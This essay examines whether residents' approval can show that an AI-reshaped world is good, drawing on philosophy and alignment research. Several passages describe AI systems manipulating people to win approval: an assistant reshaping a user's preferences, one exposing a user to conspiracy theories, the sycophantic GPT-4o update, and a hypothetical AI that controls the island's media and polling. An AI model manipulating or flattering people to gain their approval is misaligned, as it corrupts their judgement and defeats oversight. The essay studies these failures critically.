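# Human approval as the test of a world that an AI has reshaped

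## The approval test and its parts

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend, or at least in ways that are good for people. The field has no settled standard of success. *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the standard "quite hazy" and describes an early version of it, which was to have AI systems that people would happily give almost unlimited power. Suppose such a system has used that power to rebuild a society's economy and change how its people live. How would anyone tell whether this had gone well?

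One way to judge a world that an AI has reshaped is to ask the people who live in it. Under the approval test, an outcome that an AI has brought about counts as a success if the judges approve of it. A judge is anyone whose approval the test counts. Nobody has run the test on a whole society, so the available evidence comes from smaller cases, such as shoppers' ratings of a chatbot or psychiatric patients' later views of a forced stay in hospital.

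### Five parts

Stated exactly, the test runs as follows. An AI brings about a world, W. Someone asks a set of judges, J, at a time, t, whether they approve of it. The judges have some evidence, E, about W, and they hold W up against a set of alternatives, C, the comparison class. Let a(j) equal 1 if judge j approves under those conditions and 0 if not, and let |J| be the number of judges. Then W passes when

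(1/|J|) × Σ a(j) ≥ θ

or in words, when the share of judges who approve reaches the threshold θ. A tester has to fix five things: J, t, E, C and θ. The formula has no term for what the AI intended or how it got to W.

Suppose an AI has run an island's economy, schools and media for thirty years. A pollster asks the residents whether they approve of how the island has turned out, and 94% say they do. The island passes if the threshold is one half, or even nine tenths. Each of the test's five parts can still overturn this result.

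The result of an approval test depends on who counts as a judge. The 94% is a share of current residents, so it excludes people who left during the AI's first decade. If a third of the population had left in disgust, the figure would not show it. Ordinary surveys have a similar problem. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, a study across ten European countries, reports interviews with 1,353 patients three months after hospitals had admitted them against their will. Of these, 847 (62.6%) approved of the admission. But the interviewers reached only two thirds of the sample. Approval would drop to about 42% if every missing patient disapproved and rise to about 75% if every one approved. Whether approval passes a threshold of one half therefore depends on the patients who were not interviewed.

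The same study shows how the result depends on the threshold, since 62.6% is a simple majority but less than two thirds. On the island, 94% falls short of unanimity. It would also fail a rule requiring a majority in every village if the unhappy 6% all lived in one village.

The time at which people judge an outcome matters because people change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant was trained to maximise her future satisfaction, so it instead soothes her worries about her health and supports her bad eating. Alice ends up truly content and endorses what the assistant did, though she might have found the same outcome horrifying at the start.

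Real patients may shift in a similar way. *Psychiatric patients’ attitudes towards being hospitalized*, a Norwegian study, cites English research on involuntary patients. In a subsample of 59, about a quarter felt on admission that they needed to be in hospital, while 40% of the patients interviewed after a year felt that their admission had been justified. The groups and the questions differ somewhat, so the gap is only suggestive. There is also no obvious date at which to apply the test. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that any notion of alignment based on consequences leaves the time horizon unclear. The islanders might have disapproved of their world in year five, during the upheaval, and nobody knows what their grandchildren will say in year sixty.

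People's approval can change within minutes when they see new evidence. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 200 people online to shop with the help of a chatbot. Each shopper had a requirement, such as an 8K screen, and had to ask the chatbot which products met it. One version of the chatbot had been trained on feedback that evaluators gave before anyone knew how the purchase turned out. Shoppers who used it gave it an average rating of 3.74 out of 5 just after making their decision, but the average fell to 2.65 once buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement. The rate of regret, measured by whether buyers chose to return the item, was 64%. A second version, trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome, scored 3.69 before and 3.71 after, so learning the outcome does not lower people's ratings of chatbots in general. Islanders who get all their news from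 media that the AI runs are in the same position as the shoppers before they learned the outcome.

A person's vote also depends on the comparison class, which is what they compare W with. An older islander may compare the island with the poverty of year zero, while her niece may compare it with a neighbouring island that did just as well without an AI. They can agree on every fact about W and still vote differently. The same issue arises on a smaller scale whenever AI companies ask people which of two answers from a model they prefer. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the winning answer is only better than the ones it was compared with, and all of them may be wrong.

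Even with all five parts fixed, the test evaluates W, not the AI. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues that a harmful outcome cannot by itself establish that a system was misaligned, and compares this to negligence law, where courts judge an act by what one could have known beforehand. High approval doesn't show that the AI acted carefully either, since a careless AI might reach 94% approval because of thirty good harvests.

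### Why the test attracts people

People find it very hard to write down what they value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of training a robot to scramble an egg. The usual method requires a reward function, a formula that turns the robot's sensor readings into a score for how well it is doing. Nobody knows how to write a good one for this task, and a rough one tends to produce a robot that gets a high score without cooking the egg well. Writing a formula for a good society therefore looks hopeless, but the approval test doesn't need one.

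The approval test requires only that people know a good result when they see one, and often they do. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which they preferred. The robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of this feedback, although it was unclear how anyone could have written a reward function for one. The experiment supports the test up to a point, but a resident sees only a small corner of the island, not the whole result as someone watching a backflip does.

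The test also appears to leave the final judgment to the people affected. As in a referendum, no panel of experts can overrule the residents about their own lives. Anyone who insists that the 94% are mistaken has to explain what authority they have to say so, which is awkward when the residents say they are doing fine.

### Approval and its neighbours

Several things that resemble approval after the fact are easy to mistake for it.

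| Term | Meaning | On the island |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc approval | Approval of an outcome, once it exists, by people who live in it | The 94% in year thirty |
| Advance approval | Approval of an action, plan or described outcome before anyone carries it out | A vote in year zero for the AI's thirty-year plan |
| Consent | Permission from someone who is entitled to refuse | A farmer signs over her land, and could have kept it |
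| Satisfaction | Contentment with one's own life, or with a service | A teacher enjoys his job but thinks no AI should run the schools |
| Training ratings | Scores or comparisons of an AI's outputs, which its developer uses to adjust it | Residents mark the AI's replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down |
| Idealised approval | The approval people would give if they were better informed, more rational or had reflected longer | What residents would say after ten years abroad with the AI's full records |

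Advance approval already has a technical use. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train AI agents on an overseer's estimate of how useful each action will be, and leave the action's actual consequences out of the score. An agent trained this way has no incentive from its training to pursue long schemes that the overseer cannot follow. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it will also miss excellent strategies that the overseer cannot understand. The older idea of approval-directed agents, which take whichever action their overseer would rate highest, is related. In both approaches the overseer judges actions by their expected results, whereas the islanders in year thirty judge what actually happened.

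The difference between consent and approval is clearest in psychiatry, where something very close to the approval test has been used for decades under another name. Many clinicians believe that a patient's later gratitude makes up for coercion, a belief known as the "Thank you" test, according to *Coercion in psychiatric care*. A review cited in the article found that between 33% and 81% of patients look back on their involuntary admission as justified or on the treatment as beneficial. In another study it cites, 51% of committed patients said at follow-up that they had been violated as a person. Both findings can be true of the same ward, and perhaps of the same patient. Later gratitude does not make a forced admission voluntary, and a patient can also consent to an operation and bitterly regret it. On the island, people born after year zero never had the chance to refuse.

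Training ratings need a longer explanation, because they are the form in which human approval already shapes AI systems. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert sets out three steps for language models, the systems behind chatbots:

1. The developer trains a model to follow instructions and answer questions.
2. People compare answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A separate program, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any answer a score.
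3. The first model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer's software adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The link between choices and scores is usually a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

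If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A is 50%, and a one-point lead raises it to about 73%. The reward model is fitted so that its scores make people's actual choices as probable as possible. It can then score new answers without people needing to look at them.

These judgments are much narrower than a judgment of a whole world. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the clips lasted one or two seconds, and contractors spent an average of three to five seconds on each comparison. They judged a fragment of behaviour and did not have to live with the results. Lambert also describes RLHF as only one part of a larger training process, in which developers now use AI-generated feedback for some of the work that human raters used to do.

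Even in a commercial product, good ratings can quickly stop being a sign of good results. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the company went ahead. The model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days and called the launch "the wrong call". An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is probably an improvement, though satisfaction with a chatbot is still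 narrower than approval of what the chatbot does to a society.

Idealised approval is the only entry in the table that nobody actually gives. The pollster's 94% records what residents said, whereas idealised approval requires someone to work out what people would say under better conditions. Coherent extrapolated volition, for example, is a proposal to have an AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better.

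### Two difficulties

The imaginability problem is that judges cannot fully conceive of the alternatives to the world they live in, so they compare it with too few of them. A resident of the island who is under thirty has known no other arrangement there, and her parents remember only one other. The AI could have steered the island towards a vast number of futures, some perhaps far better than W, but no resident could describe more than a handful. Her approval of W may be sincere and well informed, but it doesn't show how W ranks among those futures.

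The manipulability problem is that an AI able to affect the judges, their evidence or the procedure can win approval without merit. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which an AI system can choose whether to expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially wants the system never to do it. If the system does it anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants it always to continue, so a poll taken afterwards would favour the system. Deception would also work, without changing Bob's values. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gave the name "siren worlds" to worlds that pass inspection while hiding terrible features. On the island, the AI writes the school curriculum and runs the newspapers, and it may also have drafted the pollster's question.

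## Does approval make an outcome good, or only indicate that it is?

The pollster on the island may have counted every vote correctly and still not know whether 94% approval makes the island good or only indicates that it is. On the constitutive reading of the approval test, the residents' approval makes the island good, just as a couple's enjoyment makes their dinner out a success. On the evidential reading, the island is good or bad for other reasons, and approval indicates which it is in the way a thermometer indicates a fever, usually correctly but not always.

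### The argument for the test

The best case for the test runs as follows:

1. People have authority over how their own lives go.
2. The residents have lived in the outcome, so they know at first hand what it is like.
3. They approve of it.
4. So the outcome is a success.

A person can have authority over a decision and still be wrong about it. Doctors must respect a patient's refusal of an operation, but he may lose ten good years of life by refusing. So people's authority to approve an outcome doesn't show that the outcome is good. A defender of the test must also claim either that approval makes an outcome good (the constitutive reading) or that people are usually right about their own lives (the evidential reading).

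Authority of this kind also covers only one's own life. Suppose 94,000 of the island's 100,000 people approve, and those who don't include a fisherman whose harbour the AI filled in. The majority can't approve on his behalf of how his life has gone. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, similarly argues that "you'll be glad I did it" shows at most that an action is an acceptable way to treat the person who will be glad. John may love his surprise party, but it still ruins the birthday dinner that his husband Paul had been planning. Majority voting is often a fair way to make a shared decision, and the fisherman may have to live with the result, but he is still owed an answer to his complaint and possibly a replacement harbour.

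The dead can't vote. Suppose 3,000 islanders died in year four because the AI closed the old hospitals before the new ones were ready. A pollster could count them as 3,000 votes against, which would lower approval to about 91%, and the island would still pass comfortably. But this treats a death as an unfavourable opinion. If people have authority over their own lives, the AI completely overrode the authority of those who died, and the survivors' contentment can't excuse that on behalf of the dead.

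People who were never born can't be asked whether they approve of the outcome. Guy Kahane notes in an abstract on PhilArchive that even minor changes to history would have altered the whole later sequence of births. So nearly every islander under thirty exists because the AI acted as it did, and other people would have existed if it hadn't. Philosophers dispute whether anyone owes those other people anything. On one common view, the procreative asymmetry, there is no moral reason to create a life just because it would be happy, although there is a reason not to create a miserable one. If so, the islanders who were never born have no complaint. Richard Yetter Chappell, in another abstract on PhilArchive, argues that this view loses its appeal on reflection. If he is right, a world can be worse for lacking happy people who could have existed.

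The claim about first-hand knowledge is stronger. Nobody in year zero knew what life on the rebuilt island would be like, and some things are very hard to appreciate in advance. Howard's example is a child who hates piano lessons and can't yet see what it would be like to be musical. Residents in year thirty have an advantage because they know how their lives feel. But a person would also know this inside the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which feeds its user pleasant illusions.

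The word "approve" covers several attitudes too. Howard separates endorsing a decision from accepting it. People can accept an unjust situation because they can imagine nothing better, or because resisting would demand too much of them. They can also welcome a result and condemn the choice behind it. In her example, a father gambles his child's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child can be happy about the money without thinking that the bet was justified. Likewise, an islander might tell the pollster that she approves of the island while believing that the AI had no right to take the risk.

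### If approval makes the outcome good

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Socrates is defending the view that moral values are separate from divine commands here. The same question applies to the island. Do its residents approve of it because it is good, or is it good because they approve of it?

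The view that approval makes an outcome good is hard to reconcile with how an undecided resident thinks. She considers the clinics, the schools and the fisherman's harbour, and tries to work out whether the island deserves her approval. If approval alone made the island good, she would have nothing to work out.

A defender can reply that her own desires give her grounds for approving. She wants good clinics, and the island has them. Heathwood's *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare* describes a basic dispute in ethics about this. On the desire-based view, only people's desires give them reasons to act, while on the value-based view the reasons come from objective facts about what is good. The desire-based view would support the reply but not the constitutive reading. The island would be good for her because it gives her what she wants, and her approval would only indicate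 that it does. She could be wrong about that, for instance if her local clinic had closed and she hadn't heard.

In several philosophical theories, value depends on human responses, but most of these theories require more than approval in a poll. Lewis (2009) argues in *Dispositional theories of value* that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He then asks which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. On this theory, the 94% would show that the outcome is good only if the island's residents were the right "we" and their conditions in year thirty were ideal, which is doubtful when the AI runs the newspapers. Full-information theories have a similar requirement, since they appeal to what people would want if they knew all the relevant facts.

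Disagreement is a further difficulty for these theories. If a value is whatever produces a certain response in us, it is unclear what to say when people respond differently. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this the problem of nonconvergence. Suppose the 6,000 dissenters had every fact and thought as carefully as anyone, and still disapproved. One could say that the island is good relative to the majority and bad relative to the dissenters. This is consistent, but it doesn't give the single verdict that the approval test is supposed to give.

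Fitting-attitude theories support the test even less. On these theories, something is valuable when it merits a favourable attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* contrasts them with robust realism, which holds that values exist independently of human responses. But even on a fitting-attitude theory, an actual response isn't enough. In an example from the encyclopedia, being lovable takes more than being loved, because the love has to be merited. An island could likewise have 94% approval without meriting it.

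Actual approval is enough to make an outcome good only on a very simple view, on which "good" just means "approved of by these people now". Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes a drug that warps a person's perceptions so badly that she makes terrible choices that seriously harm her, yet she is happy with every choice and glad she took the drug. The simple view implies that the drug did her good. A defender could exclude approval that comes from drugs, then approval that comes from lies, and so on. Each exclusion makes the view more believable, but which approval counts then depends on these conditions, and the pollster can't determine them from the 94% figure.

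The constitutive reading, on which approval makes an outcome good, fits some small cases. In Howard's example, a person is deciding whether to sing at a karaoke night. If she'll be glad she sang and would regret staying in her seat, that is reason enough to sing, because little else is at stake and hardly anyone else has a claim. Outcomes that change more of the world are less like this example, since more is at stake and more people have a claim.

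### Being glad of it afterwards

Even if the residents have accurate information, nobody has lied to them, and they sincerely prefer the island as it is, it doesn't follow that the AI chose well.

Harman starts with an ordinary decision about whether to spend the evening working on a paper or go to a film. She sees that tomorrow she'll be glad if she worked, so she concludes that she should work. This looks like good reasoning. She then considers a fourteen-year-old who is deciding whether to have a child. The girl knows that if she does, she'll love the child and be glad she had him, so she concludes that she should conceive now. This reasoning has the same form, but Harman thinks it is clearly bad.

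Harman finds the young mother's later gladness entirely reasonable, and rejects the objection that it is a mistake caused by love clouding her judgment. By gladness, Harman means a preference for what happened over what would have happened otherwise, not a happy feeling. The mother can see that things would have gone better overall if she had waited, and still prefer that her actual child exists.

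The error lies in a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. It holds that if someone reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer some outcome, and that she won't by then be in a worse position to know or evaluate things, she should prefer that outcome now. A matching principle for beliefs is easier to defend, because beliefs always aim at the truth, which doesn't change. What it is reasonable to prefer does change, because we come to love new people. Before the girl conceives, there is no child for her to love, so she doesn't yet have the reason that will later make her gladness reasonable.

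She would also be glad if she waited. In her twenties she would have a different child, whom Harman calls Tommy, and would prefer the life with Tommy in it. She can't decide by asking which choice would make her *more* glad, because the worse choice can produce the stronger approval. Harman describes Mary, who has four children, barely makes ends meet and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. Mary will be intensely glad if she has the baby anyway, but only mildly glad, as people are of prudent decisions, if she doesn't.

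The same thing can happen on the island without any trickery. A woman might have met her husband in a town that the AI built in year twelve, and now have two daughters with him. She approves of the island, and we would not expect her to wish that her daughters had never been born. If the AI had built a much better island, she would probably have married someone else and been just as glad of other children. Her answer to the pollster is honest and reasonable, but it is very weak evidence about which island is better.

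Harman also makes a stronger claim, that a preference can be reasonable even when the alternative was better in *every* way the person should care about. The teenage mother's case can't establish this, since her choice was better for the child she actually has. Harman relies instead on parents who decline a cochlear implant, a device that would let their deaf baby hear, and are later glad that their child became who he is. The example requires her to assume that being deaf is considerably worse than being hearing. Howard doesn't share that assumption, and notes that many deaf people would reject it. The case against the approval test doesn't depend on the assumption, because it requires only that people can reasonably be glad of an outcome that is worse overall.

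Attachment to an outcome may extend approval to the choices that led to it. Wallace (2016), in *Précis of The View from Here*, argues that affirming something we are attached to commits us to affirming whatever was necessary for it to exist. He calls this the "affirmation dynamic". For example, a young mother's love for her child commits her to affirming her decision to conceive. Wallace also discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of the painter Gauguin, who abandons his family in Paris and becomes a great artist in Tahiti. Once successful, Gauguin can't wish that he had stayed at home. Williams seems to conclude that success justified the decision, but Wallace argues that being unable to regret a choice doesn't make it right.

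Jones explains in *Regret and Affirmation* why justification after the fact is hard to make sense of. If a later outcome changes whether an earlier decision was justified, the effect seems to come before its cause. If instead the decision was justified all along, although nobody could have known it, then an agent could act recklessly, deserve criticism for it, and still have been justified. Anyone who thinks a favorable poll in year thirty can justify what the AI did in year zero faces the same dilemma.

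Wallace concludes that, for all we know, our attachments commit us to affirming historical atrocities without which the people we love would never have been born. On the island, the mother of two would have to affirm the hospital closures of year four if her daughters owe their existence to them. Jones doesn't believe that love requires this. By Wallace's reasoning, she would have to affirm the Irish Potato Famine, because people she loves would not exist without it. But no one could accuse her of loving them too little for refusing. In *Replies to Symposiasts on The View from Here* (2016), Wallace concedes that he has no argument that it is incoherent to love people while refusing to affirm what their existence depended on. He just thinks that few people manage to keep this up.

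Jones has the stronger argument, at least about what love requires. Psychologists would have to establish whether most people can keep the two judgments apart in practice. If people can't, many residents will approve of the island's whole history because they love the people in it. If they can, a pollster should ask both whether they are glad that things turned out this way and whether this was the best way for things to turn out, since someone might well answer yes to the first and no to the second.

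### What defenders can say

Harman thinks that if I'll be glad I did something, that is typically a reason to believe I should do it, though other facts can defeat this reason. She lists several: the gladness might be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, come from love and attachment, or come from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. When none of these applies, as with the paper and the film, the reasoning is fine. Even then, the gladness only indicates that she should work on the paper. The evening's work improves the paper, which explains both why she should do it and why she'll be glad. Her view therefore supports the evidential reading, but attachment and changed identity, which can defeat the evidence, are almost unavoidable after thirty years in a rebuilt society.

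A second defence appeals to respect. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin described parents' interference as a wager that their children will later see its wisdom. Howard finds much to like in this idea because it makes parents consider what the child will actually think, instead of some supposedly objective standard. This is valuable when reasonable people disagree about what is best. An AI that needed the residents' later endorsement would at least have to consider what they cared about.

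John Rawls thought later acceptance proved much less. He imagined a psychiatrist who uses shock therapy to replace a patient's philosophical belief. The patient may afterwards sincerely endorse both the new belief and the treatment, but this doesn't justify what the psychiatrist did. Howard replies that Rawls dismisses the endorsement too quickly, because all our values have causes, including our upbringing. If the patient can now give her own reasons for the new belief, her endorsement may carry some weight, though not enough to justify the treatment by itself.

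Howard's own remedy is to consider the attitudes people would have under every available option. She retells a supposedly true story about an old man from the Fratellini family of clowns, whose father broke his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The old man blessed his father for it. His gratitude may be an adaptive preference, formed by adjusting to the few options left to him. But his father should also have asked how the boy would feel if his legs were left alone. The boy would almost certainly have been glad of that too, and nobody would have had reason to distrust his gladness. For a deaf baby, by contrast, Howard expects reasonable gladness whether or not the parents choose the implant. She concludes that the parents must decide on other grounds, not that the two options are equally good.

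### Approval as evidence

Howard's comparison brings out what the 94% leaves unsaid: how the residents would have voted on a worse island. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact. Let "good" mean good by some standard other than approval, and let "pass" mean that a world passes the approval test. Then

P(good | pass) = P(pass | good) × P(good) / [P(pass | good) × P(good) + P(pass | bad) × P(bad)].

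P(good | pass) is the probability that a world is good given that it passes the test of human approval. If approval were what made a world good, we wouldn't need to calculate this probability, since every good world would pass and every bad one would fail by definition.

This example uses invented figures for 1,000 worlds, half of them good and half bad. In the first case, people approve of 90% of the good worlds and 10% of the bad ones. In the second, an AI is skilled at winning approval, and people approve of 99% of the good worlds and 98% of the bad ones.

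| | Good worlds that pass | Bad worlds that pass | Share of passing worlds that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval tracks quality | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 90% |
| The AI can win approval for almost anything | 495 of 500 | 490 of 500 | About 50% |

A pass in the first case raises the probability that a world is good from 50% to 90%. In the second case, a pass raises it from 50% to only about 50.3%, even though good worlds pass more often. The difference comes from the ratio between the pass rates of good and bad worlds, which is 9 in the first case and about 1.01 in the second.

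Failing the test can still be informative. In the second case only 15 worlds fail, 5 good and 10 bad, so a world that fails has a two-thirds chance of being bad. If approval had been 20% instead of 94%, despite the AI's skill at winning it, the islanders would have some reason to worry.

The proportion of good worlds also matters. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 worlds are good, perhaps because most attempts to remake a society go badly. If approval tracks quality as well as in the first case, 90 good worlds and 90 bad ones pass, so a world that passes has only an even chance of being good.

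Nobody knows the real pass rates. To measure them, a tester would need many rebuilt societies and some way other than approval to tell the good from the bad. But the work on gladness suggests that the pass rate for bad worlds could be high even without manipulation, because people form attachments in bad worlds too, and a moderately bad island would have plenty of happy marriages and much-loved children.

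A large number of votes doesn't solve this problem. Suppose each resident is only slightly reliable, with a 60% chance of approving a good island and a 40% chance of approving a bad one. If 100 residents judged independently and 94 approved, prior odds of 1 to 1 would rise to about 3 × 10^15 to 1 in favour of the island being good. But the votes aren't independent if all 100 residents read the same newspaper, or are all thinking of children who would not otherwise exist. If one shared influence decides every vote, the hundred votes give only as much evidence as one, and the odds are 1.5 to 1.

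## Judging a world against alternatives one cannot imagine

Limited imagination influences all the islanders. A resident comparing the island with its alternatives can go wrong in three ways. A better alternative may never occur to her. She may hear one described but fail to grasp how good it would be. Or she may grasp it well enough and still misjudge it because the island she lives on feels normal.

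The island's clinics, for example, treat a hereditary heart disease so well that few patients die of it. The resident is grateful and has never considered that the AI could have spent the same years eliminating the disease. The pollster then tells her about a possible island where people feel one another's moods directly. She understands the description but has no idea whether she would love or hate living there. He also describes a possible island with a three-day working week. She knows what a day off is like, but because she has always worked five days a week, three sounds lazy to her.

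A longer list of alternatives would help someone judging a world to consider one without heart disease, but she would still not know what it is like to feel her neighbour's moods. To think fairly about the working week, she needs to notice how her own habits influence her judgment.

### Alternatives that never occur to anyone

A Londoner who needed a leg amputated in 1800 wanted a fast surgeon, because the operation would be agony. If he said afterwards that the surgeon had done well, he was right by the standards he had. But he was comparing him only with other surgeons who operated without anaesthetic, since no surgeon in London used ether.

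Experts also overlook possibilities. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls that some early biologists expected animals to restrain their breeding if selection favoured groups with small populations. When experimenters enforced this selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females. Yudkowsky thinks the biologists had thought only of the solutions they would have used themselves.

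Yudkowsky's main example is an imaginary device that brings about whatever its owner specifies. The owner asks it to get his mother as far as possible from the centre of a burning building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the sky. He hadn't ruled this out because it hadn't occurred to him. Yudkowsky uses the story to show how much detail human values contain, and so how much a short wish leaves out. It also shows that the outcomes people imagine are not a representative sample of the possible ones. People leave out what they would never choose and what they don't know enough to think of, as a chimpanzee would never think of a nuclear weapon.

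A small calculation shows how little it proves that W, the actual island, beats every alternative on a short list. Suppose a resident thinks of k alternatives and correctly judges W to be better than all of them, while m other possible worlds never occur to her. Assume that every ranking of these m + k + 1 worlds is equally likely beforehand. Then the chance that at least one of the unimagined worlds is better than W is

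m / (m + k + 1).

Suppose someone compares a world, W, with 9 alternatives, and there are 90 others she hasn't thought of. Before she ranks any of them, each of the 100 worlds is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the best is one she hasn't thought of is 90/100, or 90%. Learning that W is the best of the 10 she has thought of doesn't change that chance, because one of them had to come top, so there is still a 90% chance that she has missed something better.

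Under the same assumption, the resident's judgment is strong evidence that W is one of the better worlds, though poor evidence that it is the best. To beat W, an unimagined world has to be the best of 11 (itself, W and the nine alternatives), so its chance is 1 in 11. She should therefore expect about 8 of the 90 unimagined worlds to be better than W, which puts W around ninth out of 100. The chance that W is in the worse half of the hundred is less than one in a thousand.

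Both results assume she drew the nine imagined alternatives at random, but people mostly imagine worlds close to ones they know. If all nine are slight variations on the poverty of year zero, beating nine is hardly more impressive than beating one. Counting them as a single alternative makes k equal to 1 and raises the expected number of better unimagined worlds from 8 to 30.

But 90% is far too high if people think of the most promising alternatives first, because most of the 90 they missed are then poor. It is also too high if the AI searched through thousands of plans and was good at picking the best. In that case, though, the confidence comes from the AI's search, and the resident's approval adds little.

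The formula does not account for how much better the other worlds are, so an island with one extra public holiday counts the same as an island without disease. Nor does it account for whether the AI could have reached those worlds from year zero. The number of worlds is also arbitrary, because one alternative can be split into fifty that differ only in a minor detail, such as the colour of the buses. Some pairs of worlds may have no ranking. These limits make the 90% unsuitable as an estimate for a real society.

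### Alternatives that a description cannot convey

Suppose the list is complete and includes a full description of the mood-sharing island. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that a description can still fail to give people what they need in order to choose. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In some decisions, people want to choose by what each life would be like for them.
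2. Nobody can know what certain experiences are like without having them. Paul's examples include becoming a vampire and having a first child.
3. Someone who hasn't had such an experience can't say how much she would value it.
4. So she can't choose rationally in the standard way, which is to weigh the value of each outcome by its probability.

Paul writes about people who have yet to choose, but the problem remains afterwards. The islander has lived in W for thirty years and knows the mood-sharing island only from a page of text. She can judge from experience that W is pleasant to live in, but not which of the two is better.

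One objection is that a resident could ask people who have had the experience, as prospective parents often do. Paul replies that someone who chooses purely on the reports of others sets aside her own point of view on how to live. This reply is awkward for defenders of the approval test, who start from the residents' authority over their own lives, because a resident's approval looks less authoritative if she has to defer to strangers about what she would value.

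Richard Pettigrew (2015), in *Transformative Experience and Decision Theory*, replies that people can treat doubt about their own values like any other doubt. Suppose the resident rates W at 70 out of 100. She thinks there is a 60% chance that she would rate the mood-sharing island at 90 and a 40% chance that she would rate it at 20. The island's expected value is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 20 = 62, so she should prefer W. This makes a rational choice possible, but it depends heavily on her guess. If she raises the 60% to 80%, the expected value becomes 76 and she should prefer the mood-sharing island. With no mood-sharers to ask, she has little basis for either figure.

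Paul's argument also applies only to choices where it matters how a life feels to the person living it. A resident can see that an island where 3,000 people didn't die in year four is better in that respect without knowing how it feels to live there.

John Stuart Mill proposed a test for such comparisons in *Utilitarianism* (1861). To learn which of two pleasures is more desirable, he would ask people who know both and go by what all or almost all of them prefer. Mill thought such people would choose a life that used their higher faculties, even if it brought more discontent. If a fool or a pig disagreed, he argued, it was because they "only know their own side of the question".

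By this standard, most islanders aren't competent judges. Only the older ones can compare W with year zero, and no islander can compare it with the mood-sharing island. Philosophers have imagined idealised judges who know all the alternatives, but these judges are hypothetical, so the pollster can't survey them.

Mill admitted that some people who know both kinds of pleasure choose the lower kind, and he explained that they had lost the capacity for the higher. People may well lose that capacity, but a tester could use the same explanation to disqualify anyone who gives an unwelcome answer. The island's AI could dismiss its emigrants by saying they had lost the ability to appreciate the place.

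A judge who has lived two lives lived one of them first, and that one affects how the other seems. A woman who moves to the mood-sharing island at forty doesn't find out what it is like to grow up there. Nobody could sample many worlds, either. Spending just one year in each of the hundred worlds in the calculation would take a century, and the judge would be a newcomer for most of it.

Many readers change a description without saying so, even when it includes everything that matters. The evidence comes from surveys about Nozick's experience machine. Its user floats in a tank while scientists stimulate her brain to give her whatever experiences she wants, and she believes they are real. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in. In Dan Weijers's survey, reported in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), 66 of 79 first-year students preferred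 reality.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that about a third of those who refused to enter Nozick's machine had rejected part of its description. Some worried that it would break down, although the story makes clear that it works. In Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2018), such failures of imagination affected 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople. These shares depend on what counts as a failure. Weijers counted people who found the machine scary or unnatural as having imagined too much, yet its artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.

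The pollster would face the same problem. He may describe an island where everyone shares moods safely, and the resident may reject it because she imagines an island where criminals read her mind.

### When the present feels normal

A small German town once had to move to make way for a mine. The authorities offered to build a new town at their own expense and gave the residents several plans. The residents chose one much like the old town, whose intricate layout had grown up over centuries and was probably inefficient. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) retell this story in *Revisiting the status quo bias* as an example of people's tendency to stick with what they have.

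Two experiments, with 311 and 316 Americans, repeated four scenarios from the 1988 study that first demonstrated people's tendency to favour an existing arrangement. Some participants saw a neutral list of options, while others saw one of the options presented as the existing arrangement. In three scenarios, about a budget, an investment and a job at a college, people chose an option more often when it was the existing one. The experiments found no substantial support for the effect in the fourth scenario, about the colour of a car.

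A survey of American electricity customers, described in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers 2013), comes closer to the approval test. One group had a reliable but expensive supply, and the other had a cheaper supply that failed more often. Researchers showed both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of each group preferred the combination they already had, and only 6% wanted what the other group had.

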